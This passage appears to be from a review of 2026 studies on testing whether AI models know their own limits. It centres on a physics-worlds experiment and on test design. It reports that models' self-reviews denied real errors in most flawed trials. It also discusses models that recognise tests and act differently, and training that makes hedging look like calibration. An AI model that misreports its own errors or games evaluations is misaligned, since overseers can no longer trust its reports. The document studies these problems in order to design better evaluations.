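Most ambiguous results require another round of testing, in which evaluators can rewrite an unclear story, explain the new rule more fully or choose harder problems that produce more errors. It is harder to rule out that the system only recognises hard problems. An easy check is to ask the system how a typical model would do on the same problem, and see whether that forecast fits the system's own results as well as its forecast about itself does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, which asked about behaviour in general, models' predictions about a generic subject matched their real behaviour at least as well as their predictions about themselves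 did, with average correlations of 0.28 and 0.24 respectively.

Evaluators can also ask a system whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer, then check what it does, as in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026). If a system says that a free third notebook would change its answer but then answers 8 again, it has recognised that the rule matters but failed to apply it. A system that says the rule makes no difference has missed its relevance.

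### Zhang's test with three physics worlds

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three imaginary worlds with changed physical rules and had the models review their own work. The study gave the models 10 to 12 observations of each world in everyday language, but not its laws.

In the F = mv world, force determines a body's speed instead of its acceleration, so a block stops as soon as nothing pulls it. Another world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and flames rise because upward is their natural direction. In Decay World, every measured quantity loses 1% of its value each second. A pendulum's swing, the temperature of sealed water and the spin of a top all decrease at this rate, even without friction or heat loss.

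Each trial had four stages:

1. **Induce:** find rules that explain the observations.
2. **Formulate:** rewrite the rules so that someone else could apply them, stating their limits.
3. **Predict:** use the rewritten rules to predict what happens in five new situations.
4. **Review:** look back over the three earlier responses for errors.

Every stage ran in a new session and received only the final text of earlier responses. This makes it easier to see where a trial went wrong, but one error can still cause another, because a rule lost in the formulation stage is not available in the prediction stage.

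Zhang fixed the prompts and pass criteria before each round of testing and recorded a hash of each file (a code calculated from its contents) so that any later edit would be visible. A full pass required success in the first three stages, including every prediction. In the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, the rules also had to be well organised, without repetition and with links between related rules. Each model had five trials per world.

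| World | Claude: full passes | GPT-5.5: full passes | Gemini: full passes | All full passes | Trials with every prediction right | Reviews that denied a real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 5 of 6 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 7 of 9 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

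The models failed in different ways. In the F = mv world, Claude found the right rules every time but dropped or distorted one while rewriting them in two trials. GPT-5.5 got all the physics right but organised its rules badly in three trials. Gemini failed to find an acceptable set of rules in four trials. In the Aristotelian world, Gemini again failed four times at induction, and many of the three models' failures came from using modern physics. For example, Claude described bodies as "denser", although density was a forbidden concept.

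In Decay World, eight of the 15 trials failed at induction, most often because the model didn't conclude that one rate applied to everything. The models never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions had the wrong size. For example, a flywheel spinning at 200 radians per second should slow to 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 73, after 100 seconds. A model that assumed energy shrank by 1% a second would get about 121, because energy depends on the square of the speed. Zhang reports that most of the wrong predictions came from this type of calculation. The observations rule out this assumption, since temperature and spin both fall by 1% a second even though they depend on energy in different ways.

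### Why the review has its own score

Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained an error in the first three stages, and the model's review denied the error in 22 of them. This happened in 6 of 10 such trials for Claude, 4 of 6 for GPT-5.5 and 12 of 14 for Gemini.

Zhang kept the review out of the pass mark because doing physics correctly and knowing when one has failed are different abilities. If a pass required both, a model that got all the physics right but reported a nonexistent error would fail, just like a model that got the physics wrong but identified exactly where. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) supports separate scores, as it found only weak correlations between how accurately models solved problems and how accurately they judged their solutions.

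The denials are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they appear, because a model that had left out a required rule could answer all of the review's questions correctly without admitting a mistake. The review asked whether the model had kept to one framework, used concepts that the observations didn't support, made predictions that didn't follow from its rules, or relied on standard physics. According to the paper's description, the review included the model's three responses but not the observations, which the model would need to check its rules.

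Zhang also does not report how often reviews found errors in sound work, so a model that always reported an error would get a perfect score. Zhang could have measured the false alarm rate on the 15 trials with no error in the first three stages.

### How far the other results can be trusted

As with the Tower of Hanoi, all-or-nothing scoring magnifies small failures. In Decay World, the models passed none of the 15 trials, although 37 of their 60 numerical predictions (62%) were right. At that accuracy, a model whose errors were independent would get all four numerical predictions in a trial right only about 14% of the time.

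Strict marking also gives the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds the same result, 6 passes each, even though every prediction was right in 14 of the 15 F = mv trials and only 9 of the 15 Aristotelian ones. Zhang writes that Gemini brought back ordinary physics in its four failed inductions in the F = mv world. Yet in three of those trials all its predictions were right for that world, so it must have kept enough of the unfamiliar rule to apply it. Its rules may have broken one of the criteria without being Newtonian overall.

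The banned words also cause failures that may have little to do with understanding. In each world, the models had to avoid terms such as "friction" and "energy", and they failed even if they used one only to say that it didn't apply. The ban makes it harder to recite textbook physics, but it also tests how well a model can avoid certain words. A control world with ordinary physics, the same banned words and the same four stages would show how many trials fail for this reason. It would also give the study the familiar version it lacks.

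Some of the required answers went beyond the observations. In one Aristotelian scenario, someone releases a feather in an airless chamber. The correct answer was that the situation is impossible, as Aristotle believed. But none of the 12 observations mentions empty space, and one says that a pebble falls faster through air than through honey. It was therefore reasonable for a model to infer that the feather would simply fall, but Zhang lists this among the errors. The Decay World observations give rates for a spring, hot water and a top, but not for the marble whose orbit shrinks. A cautious model that applied the 1% rule only to the measured systems would fail.

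Marking was difficult too. Two language models, Claude and GPT, judged every response, and a person reviewed their disagreements if they disagreed on more than 25% of the cases, which they did in all three worlds. The table shows how often each model's verdict matched the person's on these disagreements in the first round audited this way.

| World | Disagreements | Claude matched the person | GPT matched the person |
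|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's mechanics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| F = mv | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Neither judge was reliably better. In Decay World, GPT sometimes reported a banned word that wasn't in the response or objected to a word that wasn't on the list. Human review corrected such mistakes when the judges disagreed, but any error both judges made would have gone unnoticed. Zhang is the paper's only author, so the person who invented the worlds and wrote the criteria probably also settled the disputes.

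Fixing the criteria in advance doesn't remove all discretion. The main results for the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds come from later rounds, after Zhang added an instruction to use as few rules as possible. Zhang discloses this, and the earlier rounds have their own fixed files. The new instruction raised the number of passes in both worlds, which shows that the results depend on the prompt.

The samples are also very small. With 6 passes in 15 trials, the 95% interval for the true pass rate runs from about 20% to 64%. In the Aristotelian world, GPT-5.5 passed 4 of 5 trials (95% interval 38% to 96%) and Claude passed 2 of 5 (12% to 77%), so the study can't establish which is better there. Zhang describes the results as patterns in the 45 trials, not as estimates for a larger population. More trials would narrow the intervals, but a claim about unfamiliar physics in general would require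 testing more worlds.

### How many problems a test needs

Suppose a system gets 80% of familiar problems right and 70% of changed ones. If the two sets are independent and contain *n* problems each, the margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

With 100 problems in each set, the margin of error is about 12 points, so a 10-point fall could be due to chance. With 1,000, it is about 4 points.

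Families of matched problems make better use of the same number of questions. If *d* is the share of families in which the two versions have different results and *g* is the gap in accuracy, then

margin = 1.96 × √((*d* − *g*²)/*n*)

If 15% of the families go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, *d* is 0.20 and *g* is 0.10. With 100 families, the margin is about 8.5 points. Evaluators would need about 150 such families to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point fall, or about 290 problems in each set if they used two unrelated sets.

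These figures assume that each family is independent of the others. A program can produce 1,000 problems by putting new numbers into 100 templates, but a system that fails one problem from a template will often fail the rest. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 problems provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. Adding problems from new templates therefore provides more information than adding the same number from existing templates.

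Measuring self-knowledge requires enough errors as well as enough problems. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of a little over 0.1. With 95 right and 5 wrong, the margin is roughly 0.2, which makes the result almost useless. Evaluators should therefore choose problems that the system gets wrong fairly often, at least in some versions. Comparing two systems requires even more data. With 100 families each, the margin on the difference between their transfer gaps would again be about 12 points.

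### Testing abilities in other kinds of system

The design described so far assumes a system that can read problems and state a percentage, which many AI systems can't do. Meertens and colleagues propose a method that could also apply to a delivery robot or a swarm of drones. They want a test to suit the system's domain, cover several dimensions, work for individuals or groups, and predict success at tasks while measuring more general abilities.

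In this method, evaluators choose a dimension of awareness, such as spatial or metacognitive awareness, then an ability within it, and then a set of tasks that exercise the ability in different conditions. An ability here means reliable success that isn't coincidental. The tasks can differ between systems as long as they target the same ability, much as psychologists adapt a test of self-control for different animals. Evaluators score the results for reliability across repeated trials, robustness when conditions get worse and flexibility in new conditions, and report the scores as a profile instead of a total.

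A warehouse robot's familiar task might be to carry a standard box across a dry floor. Evaluators could change the task's surface by using boxes of another colour, and change a rule by making the floor slippery, so the robot needs more distance to stop. The robot could forecast whether it will succeed by accepting or refusing a load, and decline by calling a person. These tests would measure flexibility and part of what Meertens and colleagues call metacognitive awareness, which includes judging one's confidence and deciding when to opt out.

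The method has an important advantage over a fixed set of questions, because evaluators must state which ability the tasks are meant to measure before they interpret a score. Meertens and colleagues also warn against assuming that more awareness is always better. They cite a robot swarm experiment that varied how precisely the robots knew the location of boxes and how much they knew about their own faults. The swarm was not most efficient when the robots had the most detailed information of both kinds.

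But the proposal leaves the tasks and measures open by design. It doesn't specify how many conditions are enough, how difficult the new ones should be or what result would show that an ability is absent. An evaluator could meet all its general requirements with changes so mild that a system relying on a shortcut would pass. The combined design's matched families and fixed criteria would fill much of this gap.

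### Self-knowledge across subjects

Other proposals from 2026 examine whether self-knowledge itself transfers. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested up to 16 models in each of eight experiments. Wang measured confidence through five kinds of behaviour, each in a fresh session, to avoid relying on one way of asking about it: betting points on an answer, declining to answer, choosing between an easy and a hard question, calling on a tool or a person, and hedging in an ordinary reply. If a model bets heavily on the questions it declines, at least one of those two measures is misleading.

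Wang found that how well models judged themselves in one subject had little influence on tasks that used the same skill in another. Models were also overconfident about tasks that combined two subjects. In a set of 112 such tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% right. Some of this overconfidence could come from failing to combine probabilities. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each part right and the parts are independent, it has a 49% chance of getting both right, so it could judge each subject well and still overestimate its chance of completing the whole task.

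Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose a broader profile that covers calibration, resistance to suggestion and stability across contexts, among other traits. They argue that a ranking shows which system scored higher but not how people should supervise it. The pattern table supports this, since several rows describe systems that are equally accurate on familiar problems but would need different precautions. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced Google DeepMind's framework for measuring cognitive abilities and a public contest to build evaluations for it.

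### Threats to a combined test

Publishing the problems risks contamination. Zhang released the prompts, responses and correct predictions for all three physics worlds, which lets other researchers check the work but makes those worlds less suitable for testing future models. Evaluators can keep the current problems private and publish retired problems and the method for writing new ones. The new problems need new rules as well as new numbers, because a system may have learned the template.

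Training can also raise a model's score without improving the ability being measured. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out that a model can learn to say "I may be wrong" while remaining badly calibrated, and they recommend adaptive questions and newly generated scenarios in place of a fixed checklist. Even training on real results may teach a model less than its improved scores suggest. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained vision-language models to predict their own accuracy. Before training, the models' average forecasts for different kinds of task were 13 to 16 points too high, and afterwards they were within 2 points of the models' actual accuracy. But the models learned no more about which kinds of task were hard for them than when trained on another model's results.

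Testing self-knowledge on subjects outside the training material guards against this. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), models trained only on trivia questions also became better at separating what they knew from what they didn't on a set of reasoning questions. The paper treats this as evidence of transfer but warns that judging whether one remembers a fact differs from judging whether one can solve a problem.

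A system can also easily recognise a combined test, because few users ask for a forecast, an answer, a confidence level and a review. To check whether this affects the results, evaluators can place some of the same problems in ordinary-looking work, without asking for forecasts, and compare accuracy. Wang's measure of hedging in free replies would still give some information about confidence in that work. If accuracy or hedging changes a lot between the two settings, the test results don't describe normal use. If neither changes, the system may still have recognised both settings as tests, so the disguised problems need to resemble real requests as closely as possible.

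Finally, the harness may supply the self-knowledge that the model lacks. Wang gave models two-part tasks and counted how often they went ahead alone in a weak subject and got it wrong. Showing the models their own past scores made no significant difference. When an outside program used those scores to decide what the models could attempt, this rate of confident failure fell from 60.0% to 14.3%, though other figures in the paper imply a smaller fall, from about 56% to 21%. Part of the fall comes from the measure itself, which doesn't count tasks that the program stopped or passed on. Evaluators can separate the model's contribution from the harness's by running the same problems with the full harness and with a minimal one that stores nothing and makes no decisions. A company that plans to use the outside program needs the full-harness result, but a claim that the model knows its own limits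 must be based on the minimal-harness result.
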